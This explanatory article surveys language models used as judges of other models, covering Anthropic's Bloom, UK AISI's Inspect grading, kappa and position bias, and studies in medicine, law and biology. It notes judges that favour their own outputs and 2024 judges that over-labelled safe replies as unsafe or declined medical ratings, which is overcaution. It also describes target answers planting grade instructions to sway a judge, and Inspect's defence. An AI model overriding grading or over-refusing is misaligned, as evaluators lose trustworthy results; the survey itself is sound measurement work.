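# Language models as assessors of other language models: reliability, pace and limits

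## What it means for a language model to assess another

An evaluation of a language model is a set of tasks used to measure what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies evaluate the models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT before releasing them, government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, and academic researchers compare models with one another. Language models now do more and more of this work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations, often with a language model as the grader, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

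An evaluation has four jobs: writing the questions or scenarios, putting them to the model under test (the *target*), judging each output, and turning the judgments into a result that a person can read and act on. When a test goes beyond a single question, the second job includes keeping up the other side of a conversation.

In some evaluations, models do all four. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A researcher supplies a description of a behaviour, such as a tendency to feed a user's delusions, with example conversations if there are any. One model expands the description into an account of what to look for, then writes scenarios, each with a situation, an invented user and standing instructions for the target. Another model, the *auditor*, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target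 tries to use. The *judge*, also a model, scores the finished *transcript* (the full record of the conversation) from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. A "meta-judge" then uses the scores and the judge's summaries to write a report on the whole batch.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three batches of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. The four tests took only a few days to devise, refine and generate. The researchers still had to define the behaviours, read sample conversations and adjust the settings, and they scored 40 transcripts by hand to check the judge. Petri, a related tool from Anthropic, has an auditor hold more open-ended conversations to look for behaviour that nobody specified in advance.

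Many evaluations use language models for less than this. A multiple-choice exam needs no judge, since a few lines of code can check the target's answers against the correct ones. Some evaluators write the tasks themselves and use a model only to search the transcripts afterwards for signs that something went wrong.

### Why evaluators turned to judges

Software without a language model can grade an answer only by looking for particular words or patterns in it, a method that quickly fails on open-ended text. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of hacking challenges on which a model scored unexpectedly low. In some transcripts, the model declined to carry out key steps, so the researchers searched all the transcripts for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because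 models of different generations worded their refusals differently and some refusals contained none of the obvious words. The researchers eventually gave the transcripts to a language model, with definitions of four degrees of refusal.

People can read for meaning, but they are slow and cost money. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the growing volume of evaluations as the reason for automating grading. The problem is worst where only a specialist can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls expert grading a primary bottleneck. The paper's own judges, or "autograders", cost less than a thousandth as much as even non-expert graders.

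The first automatic graders of free text counted overlapping words. BLEU, from 2002, scores a machine translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human translation, and ROUGE, from 2004, does much the same for summaries. Neither is much use for grading a travel post about Hawaii, where two good answers may have hardly a phrase in common. By early 2023 chatbots were routinely answering such requests, and that March the developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, published a comparison graded by GPT-4. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) followed with a systematic study, in which GPT-4 matched human preferences about as often as people matched each other's. The study also showed that older tests had missed differences in how well models answer open-ended questions. Vicuna-13B scored 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test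 of knowledge, and LLaMA-13B, the base model it was built from, scored 47.0. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 gave them 6.39 and 2.61 out of 10.

### From prompt to verdict

Most judges are ordinary language models prompted with the question, the target's answer and usually a *rubric*, which gives the criteria and scale for the verdict. The prompt may also contain a reference answer or a few examples of good grading.

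UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes how its evaluation software, Inspect, uses a judge model to grade a target model's answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the criterion is that the answer should name Paris. Inspect copies the question, the criterion and the target's answer into a template, each between markers that carry a fresh random code. The code is a precaution because the target's answer might contain text that imitates the template or instructions to give a particular grade. The template includes instructions for the judge to reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A simple search rule then extracts the last grade in the judge's output, so that a "GRADE: C" the judge quoted from the target's answer does not count.

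Inspect turns the grades into ones and zeros, with an optional half for partial credit, and averages them. When the software can't find a grade in the judge's output, UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats this as a failure of the measuring instrument and leaves the answer out of the average. If one of four answers is graded correct, one is graded incorrect, one is lost to a software error and one has an unreadable verdict, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the two graded answers. By default, the model being tested grades its own answers unless the evaluator names a grading model.

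A judge model can assess one answer at a time or two together. The invented prompt below is *pointwise*, meaning that the judge scores a single answer. The prompt also includes a reference answer.

```
Grade the answer below, which a chatbot gave to a member of the public.

Question: Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?
Answer: [the target's answer]
Reference answer: Starch in bread recrystallises faster at fridge
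temperature.

3 = gives the right cause and explains it in plain words
2 = gives the right cause but explains it badly or not at all
1 = gives a wrong cause, or none

Explain your reasoning in two or three sentences. Then write
"Score: 1", "Score: 2" or "Score: 3" on the last line.
```

The *pairwise* form shows the judge two answers and asks for the better one.

```
Two chatbots answered the question below. Decide which answer explains
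the cause more accurately and clearly. Ignore length and order.

Question: Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?
Answer A: [first chatbot's answer]
Answer B: [second chatbot's answer]

Explain your choice in two or three sentences. Then write "A", "B" or
"Tie" on the last line.
```

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the pairwise judge as a function that takes an instruction *i* and two responses, *r<sub>m</sub>* and *r<sub>n</sub>*, and returns either *m* or *n*, with no option for a tie. The wording of prompts for judges has changed little. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate an answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and the template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a much simpler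 format. Its judges may output only a single character, A or B, and the researchers record the probability that the model assigned to each letter, which distinguishes narrow preferences from clear ones.

Pairwise judging suits a contest between two chatbots, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for 6 models to 190 for 20. It also needs a second answer to compare with, and Dev and colleagues point out that there may not be one. Knowing that a model's laboratory advice beats another model's reveals little about whether it is good enough to be dangerous. Pointwise scores measure this more directly, but they can miss small differences between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is also prone to *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer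 because of where it appears in the prompt. A common precaution is to run every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times.

A reference answer matters most when the answers being judged could mislead the judge. In Zheng and colleagues' study, one arithmetic problem asked for the total price of some books. GPT-4 got the right total, $280, when it was given only the question. When it had to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it reworked the sum, arrived at $295 and declared that answer correct. Over ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers first had it solve each problem separately and then put its solution into the prompt as a reference. The sample is tiny, but it shows that solving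 a problem and grading answers to it are different abilities.

### Measuring agreement with people

To find out whether a judge is any good, evaluators usually compare its verdicts with human ones, which then serve as *reference labels*. Suppose a person and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers, with this result:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Person passes** | 80 | 5 | 85 |
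| **Person fails** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The *raw agreement* is the share of answers on which the two give the same verdict. Here it is 80 + 5 out of 100, or 85%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every answer regardless of content would also reach 85%.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall pass rate but handed out the verdicts at random. Here they would both pass an answer 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the time and both fail it 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of the time, which gives a chance agreement of 78%. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the judge actually covers:

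κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

Two further figures show where the errors lie. The *true positive rate* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 80 of 85, or 94%. The *true negative rate* is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 5 of 15, or 33%. This judge therefore passes two out of every three bad answers, which the overall figure of 85% does not show. It is close to useless when the bad answers are the ones that matter, as when an evaluator is looking for harmful advice.

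The same 85% agreement rate can also come from a much better judge. If the person and the judge each pass half of the answers, chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A raw agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of answers that each of them passed.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and recommend kappa as the headline figure for this reason, which seems right. On the MT-bench questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, and the paper attributes the gap to chance agreement. But with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) in equal shares, chance agreement is one third, and a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the paper leaves out of its raw agreement. The paper also states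 that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it, as the example above shows.

For scores on a scale, evaluators often report a *rank correlation* such as Spearman's, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches a person's. In Gupta and colleagues' check on 40 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have the same correlation, but because Bloom counts a behaviour as present from a score of 7 upwards, every true 5 would become a positive finding. This is presumably why Gupta and colleagues also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. They found the closest agreement with people at the two ends of the scale.

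### Reliability and validity

A judge can agree with itself without agreeing with people. *Reliability* is whether the judge gives the same verdict each time it sees the same item, and *validity* is whether the verdict measures the quality it is meant to measure. A pairwise judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same verdicts every time it is run on the same pairs. But if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge will be right half of the time, and its kappa will be 0.

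A language model judge can give highly repeatable verdicts that still depend on the order of the answers, so testing only for repeatability can make it look more reliable than it is. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison several times, with the answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeatability of all the judges they checked, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet reversing the order changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-bench items and on 37% of the items in a harder set with objectively correct answers.

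The order of the answers in each test pair can hide a judge that always picks the first one. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges, loads by default with the preferred answer first in every pair, so this judge would have a raw agreement of 100%. Kappa also fails here, because when all the reference labels are the same, observed and chance agreement are equal, and good and bad judges both score 0. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

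Poor reliability limits validity, since a judge that gives the same answer different scores must be wrong at least some of the time. Gupta and colleagues had several models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Averaging repeated judgements can reduce this noise, but it will not correct a consistent preference for the answer shown first.

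Validity is harder to establish, because it depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure qualities that a machine scores easily instead of the ones they care about. It advises them to check every judge model against human verdicts on a representative sample. Dubois and colleagues consider one careful person enough to judge a plain fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but they want several for harmfulness, quality or tone, because people will disagree. In those cases, a judge model's verdict that differs from the majority label may still match the view of a reasonable minority.

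## How often judges agree with people on everyday answers

The best-known evidence for language model judges comes from ordinary requests to chatbots. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench to test how well chatbots handle these requests. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, the chatbot writes a travel post about Hawaii, then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

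Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. The researchers asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers, and collected about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever the order changed its verdict. They then measured how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person, and how often two people agreed with each other.

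| Answers to the first question | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 33% | 50% |

On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties counted, and people agreed with each other 67% of the time. So GPT-4 predicted one person's preference about as well as another person did.

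The commonly quoted 85% covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes. The rest involved a tie, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. Leaving out ties can make a poor judge look nearly as good as a better one. Zheng and colleagues also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors question two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 83%. With ties, the figures were 64% and 54%.

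Agreement also rose with the gap between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. It is therefore likely to be nearer 70% when an evaluator is choosing between two good chatbots. Even when agreement is high, a judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its errors tend to favour one of them.

When participants disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The study can't show whether GPT-4 had noticed things they had missed or was just persuasive.

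### Newer judges

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks, producing about 541,000 judgments. They used a set of 2,391 comparisons from MT-bench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The table gives raw agreement, kappa and the judge's rank by kappa for ten of the 21 judges.

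| Judge | MT-bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 / 0.511 (1st) | 0.964 / 0.841 (2nd) | 0.956 / 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 / 0.489 (2nd) | 0.956 / 0.875 (1st) | 0.943 / 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 / 0.486 (3rd) | 0.791 / 0.545 (13th) | 0.921 / 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 / 0.465 (5th) | 0.664 / 0.283 (20th) | 0.892 / 0.769 (17th) |
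| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 / 0.457 (7th) | 0.812 / 0.606 (9th) | 0.940 / 0.879 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 / 0.451 (8th) | 0.667 / 0.309 (18th) | 0.883 / 0.745 (18th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 / 0.430 (17th) | 0.868 / 0.715 (5th) | 0.920 / 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 / 0.406 (18th) | 0.645 / 0.289 (19th) | 0.829 / 0.616 (21st) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 / 0.392 (20th) | 0.656 / 0.271 (21st) | 0.852 / 0.679 (19th) |
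| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 / 0.376 (21st) | 0.696 / 0.372 (16th) | 0.901 / 0.798 (15th) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the furthest, from 5th on MT-bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all of them. (The paper says that Claude Opus 4.6 was too, but its own figures put it fourth on RewardBench.)

Some of this movement is noise. Neighbouring judges' kappas on MT-bench differ by 0.007 on average, while the sampling error on each kappa, with 2,391 items, is roughly 0.014. But noise can't account for Llama's result on JudgeBench, where it chose the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for guessing. Evidently, a judge that is good at predicting which answer people will like can still be bad at noticing which one is wrong.

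The researchers switched off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, to keep the comparison fair. Some judges might have done better on JudgeBench with reasoning on.

Repeatability was high for nearly every judge, with scores from 0.888 to 0.992 on MT-bench across three to five runs. The effect of reversing the order of the two answers varied much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of the MT-bench pairs and 2% of the JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% and 25%, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 38% of the JudgeBench pairs. When one answer is objectively correct, a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong one of the two times, so GPT-4o-mini was wrong in at least 19% of its JudgeBench judgments.

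Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, defined as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's score is hard to reconcile with its changed verdicts on 19% of the MT-bench pairs, which can move the first answer's win rate at most 9.5 percentage points from one half unless there are ties. A judge with a low score can still be inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013 but changed its verdict on 14% of pairs, presumably because some changes favoured the first answer and others the second. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret than the position-bias score.

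### How much of the gap is chance?

The headline finding of Norman and colleagues is that raw agreement on MT-bench overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points, which is the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Chance accounts for only part of it, since the raw agreement leaves out ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two figures could describe the same set of verdicts only if chance agreement were 69%:

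(0.849 − 0.691) / (1 − 0.691) ≈ 0.511

The real figure is about one third, so the kappa almost certainly includes the ties.

If so, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini agreed with people on about 67.4% of all the items. Leaving out the ties then accounts for 17.5 points of the gap (from 84.9 to 67.4), and the correction for chance accounts for the other 16.3 (from 67.4 to 51.1), which is only about half of the gap.

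The older GPT-4 results support this, because Zheng and colleagues reported agreement both with and without ties. Agreement was 66% with ties and 85% without, and correcting for chance gives kappas of 0.49 and 0.70. Norman and colleagues' rule of thumb that 85% agreement on MT-bench means a kappa of about 0.48 is therefore right only if the 85% excludes ties and the kappa includes them. When both are calculated on the same items, kappa is about 15 points lower than raw agreement.

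The gap between raw agreement and kappa is smaller on RewardBench, about 10 points on average, which Norman and colleagues attribute to the balance of the labels. A simpler explanation is that the judges were right more often. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap equals the judge's error rate. For GPT-5.4, whose raw agreement on RewardBench was 0.940, this formula gives a kappa of 0.880, and the paper reports 0.879.

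A kappa of 0.5 on MT-bench is about as high as the agreement between two people. The 63% and 67% human agreement rates, with ties counted, correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. The best judges of 2026 reach that level, and so did GPT-4 in 2023. This leaves little room for a better judge to score higher on MT-bench. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 there, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

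### Other kinds of answers

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. It combines 20 existing sets of human ratings, with over 70,000 items in total, into a collection called JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench). The items include translations, summaries, recipes, chatbot replies and sentences that may be ungrammatical. Eleven models rated them, in most cases using the instructions the human raters had received.

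GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 for categorical ratings and an average rank correlation of 0.50 for scores. But its results varied so much by task that these averages are of little use to someone evaluating a particular one. Its kappa was 0.84 for choosing the answer that followed an instruction and 0.72 for checking one-sentence summaries against news articles, where the estimated human ceiling was 0.74. For judging whether a chatbot's reply was safe, its kappa was as low as −0.24, worse than chance.

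Some of the worst results came more from caution than from misunderstanding. On the safety ratings, the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". On a set of medical questions, GPT-4o gave a usable rating only 35% of the time, and the researchers replaced the missing ratings with random ones. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may well refuse less.

The human ceilings should also be interpreted with care. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated them by comparing one rater with the combined verdict of all the raters. On a set of conversations called Topical Chat, this gave a ceiling of 0.58, although the three raters' agreement with each other was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance. The ceiling was probably so much higher because each rater's own vote formed a third of the combined verdict. A model has no vote in that verdict, so falling short of the ceiling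 doesn't show that it is worse than a person.

All the models agreed with people more closely about human-written text than about machine-written text. This matters for evaluating language models because nearly all the text judged in such evaluations is machine-written. The two kinds of text came from different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Judges do much better when they only need to compare an answer with a reference. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. The judges and three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, far above the level for MT-bench preferences.

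Han and colleagues used two tests. The first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 judges passed. But a judge can correlate well with annotators even if its scores are consistently too high or too low. In the paper's illustration, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The second test compared each judge's kappa with the kappas among the annotators. Han and colleagues classed 23 judges as "human-like" because their kappas were within one standard deviation of the human average, and four as "super-consistent" because theirs were more than one standard deviation above it.

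Of the 54 judges, 27 agreed with the annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other, or more closely. The distinction between "super-consistent" and "human-like" judges means little. The super-consistent judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, but GPT-4.5 was classed as human-like with a kappa of 0.806. The standard deviation also comes from only three annotators.

Mixtral 8x22B came first, although it came last on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study. Judging some of its own answers may have helped, since experiments have found that judges can favour their own outputs. But the main difference between the two tests is probably that this one gave judges a reference answer. Checking whether an answer says the same thing as a reference is mostly reading comprehension, while choosing between two mathematical solutions requires finding the mistake.

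### Which people?

A judge's agreement with people also depends on who the people are. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems about the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes score the same summaries. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

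Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so carelessness doesn't explain why the judge's scores correlated so weakly with theirs. The judge wasn't the problem either, since the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. Moving from the smallest judge model to one 64 times larger raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at about 0.05 or below.

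The two panels seem to have responded to different things. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they were rating. It explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article instead, so they can't be used to find out which system writes the best summaries.

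Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. One possibility is that the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores, and the crowdworkers did not. The result would also look much the same if the crowdworkers' ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, but such a mix-up would not change those figures.

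Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite. Where people had given scores, all the models they tested agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. But the experts and non-experts had mostly rated different things. For example, professional translators had scored translations, while non-experts had scored how plausible a reply was in a conversation. Narayanan's comparison is cleaner because both panels rated the same summaries, although it covers only one dataset and one family of models.

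That limitation is hard to fix because few datasets allow the comparison. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval had separate ratings of each item from two panels and several systems to compare. Most of the others had merged their ratings into a single label or had only one group of raters. Anyone who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" should at least say which humans, because agreeing with a professional panel is a different test from agreeing with crowdworkers or graduate students.

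### Answers with more than one defensible rating

A single rater can also see more than one answer as reasonable. For example, the comment "Nice work, genius" could be friendly or sneering, so a rater who is asked whether it is toxic, without more context, may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks allow only one answer, so both the rater and the judge have to pick one.

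A judge model and human raters can assess a comment the same way but label it differently, because they choose differently when both labels seem reasonable. Suppose raters are asked whether a comment is toxic, and 40% consider only "yes" reasonable, 30% only "no", and 30% both. If everyone in the last group chooses "yes" to be cautious, 70% of the panel will label the comment toxic. A judge with the same split over repeated runs, but which chooses "no" whenever both answers seem reasonable, will label it toxic only 40% of the time. The majority labels are then opposite, and the judge is counted as wrong.

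An even split between "yes" and "no" could mean that half the raters are sure of each answer, or that all of them think both are fine and choose at random, and collecting more votes won't show which. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' underlying views can be recovered from single choices only if the task provides an option for every combination of answers that a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. The alternative is to ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. The paper calls the marked answers a *response set*.

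Whether raters must choose one answer or can choose several can change which judge an evaluator picks. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first when people and judges had to choose one answer, and Mistral Small came seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions about toxicity were 30% less consistent with people's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports a worst case of 31%.

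Response sets also let whoever uses the results decide how to treat unclear cases. The moderator of a children's forum may want to remove every comment that someone could reasonably call toxic, while a newspaper may want to remove only the clear cases. When raters must choose a single answer, they make that decision in advance, according to their own habits.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

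None of these measures tells an evaluator when agreement is good enough to stop paying for human ratings. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It asks whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items, and it works like this:

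1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the model's label matches them.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person (*ρ<sub>f</sub>*) and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (*ρ<sub>h</sub>*). Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
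3. Test whether *ρ<sub>f</sub>* is significantly greater than *ρ<sub>h</sub>* − *ε*. The allowance *ε* gives the model some credit for being cheaper and easier to use.
4. Repeat this for each annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose there are 100 items and three annotators. With the first annotator set aside, the model does better on 12 items, the annotator does better on 20, and they do equally well on 68. Then *ρ<sub>f</sub>* is 0.80 and *ρ<sub>h</sub>* is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 0.68, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the model wins. If the result is the same for the other two annotators, the model passes. With an allowance of 0.1, it would fail.

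In this example, the model passes although it did worse than every person it would replace. Accepting that may be sensible when human labels are expensive, but passing the alternative annotator test means a model is as good as a person only if the allowance is zero. Evaluators should choose the allowance before they see the results, and report it.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and method passed. This count is generous, because an evaluator normally has to choose a model and a prompt without trying them all. Giving the models examples of good labels generally helped, but asking them to reason step by step did not.

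The test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether the labels in the mixed set agree about as well as those in the all-human set. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

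## How judges compare with experts in medicine, law, biology and professional work

The specialist answers that cost the most to grade by hand are also those on which a judge is most likely to miss a mistake. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested different ways of prompting a judge on four sets of answers that people had already graded:

- 235 argumentative essays by American school pupils, with grades from 1 to 6.
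- 48 answers by Mistral-7B, a small model, to questions about laboratory techniques in biology. Three biologists with doctorates checked each one against a list of up to 22 required points.
- 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, with grades from 0 to 6 by biologists.
- 596 answers to harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench. The score, from 0 to 3, is the number of graders who thought the model had complied.

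### Plain and elaborate grading methods

The simplest of the five methods, the *single rubric*, puts the instructions, the scale and the answer into one prompt. In *metaprompting*, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The *list-of-items* method has the judge check one required point at a time and adds up the results. *Criteria decomposition* splits a general rubric into smaller criteria, each with its own weight. *Prompt optimisation* uses the program DSPy to search for the wording that produces the smallest error. Criteria decomposition and prompt optimisation need graded examples to tune on, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write answers meant to earn a particular score. They kept only the answers that a second model gave the intended score.

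The table shows the average difference between GPT-4.1's scores and the human scores, as a fraction of the scale. An error of 0.134 on the essays is about two thirds of a grade.

| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
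| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single rubric came first or close to first on every set, and some of the elaborate methods failed badly. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation fitted the invented examples too closely. On the DNA orders, four of the five judge models had the same error, 0.188, with the optimised prompt, probably because it made them all give nearly the same scores.

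The paper's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, measures the benefit of using a better model rather than a plain prompt. The baseline judges also used a single rubric but ran on weaker models, such as GPT-4.1 nano. The evidence for the plain prompt comes from comparisons like those in the table, where the model stays the same.

Smaller models sometimes needed a more structured grading method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 with the single rubric to 0.155 when it checked one point at a time.

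### What the judge saves

Dev and colleagues also paid a few non-experts to grade. Three administrative assistants took about five hours each to grade 47 essays, at a cost of $300 per person. GPT-4.1 can grade 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19, which makes it roughly 1,500 times cheaper and 1,800 times faster. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology took about four hours to grade the biology answers, at $240 each. GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. At the rates of a crowdworking platform, people would still cost about 400 times as much. (The paper gives 726 times for the essays, but its own figures of $79.90 and $0.19 give about 420.)

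GPT-4.1 was also about 3 percentage points more accurate on the essays. On the biology answers, its error was 0.120, compared with an average of 0.187 for the research assistants. The researchers' most cautious analysis reduces this gap to 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. That analysis appears to compare GPT-4.1 with only one of the three assistants, whose error was 0.137. If so, a careful non-expert may do about as well as GPT-4.1.

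Three people per task are too few to settle this, and all of them came from one institution. The five judge models date from before 2026, and none was a reasoning model. The savings also don't account for the expert labels needed to check the judge. In specialist biology, the alternative to a judge model is usually a biologist rather than a research assistant.

### Law

Legal graders are known to disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 people marked the same 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average.

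BenGER is a test of German legal reasoning. Its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is given the exam question, a reference solution and the answer, and scores the answer on ten qualities worth 100 points in total. To check the judge, the researchers selected 45 answers: 15 by people working alone, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

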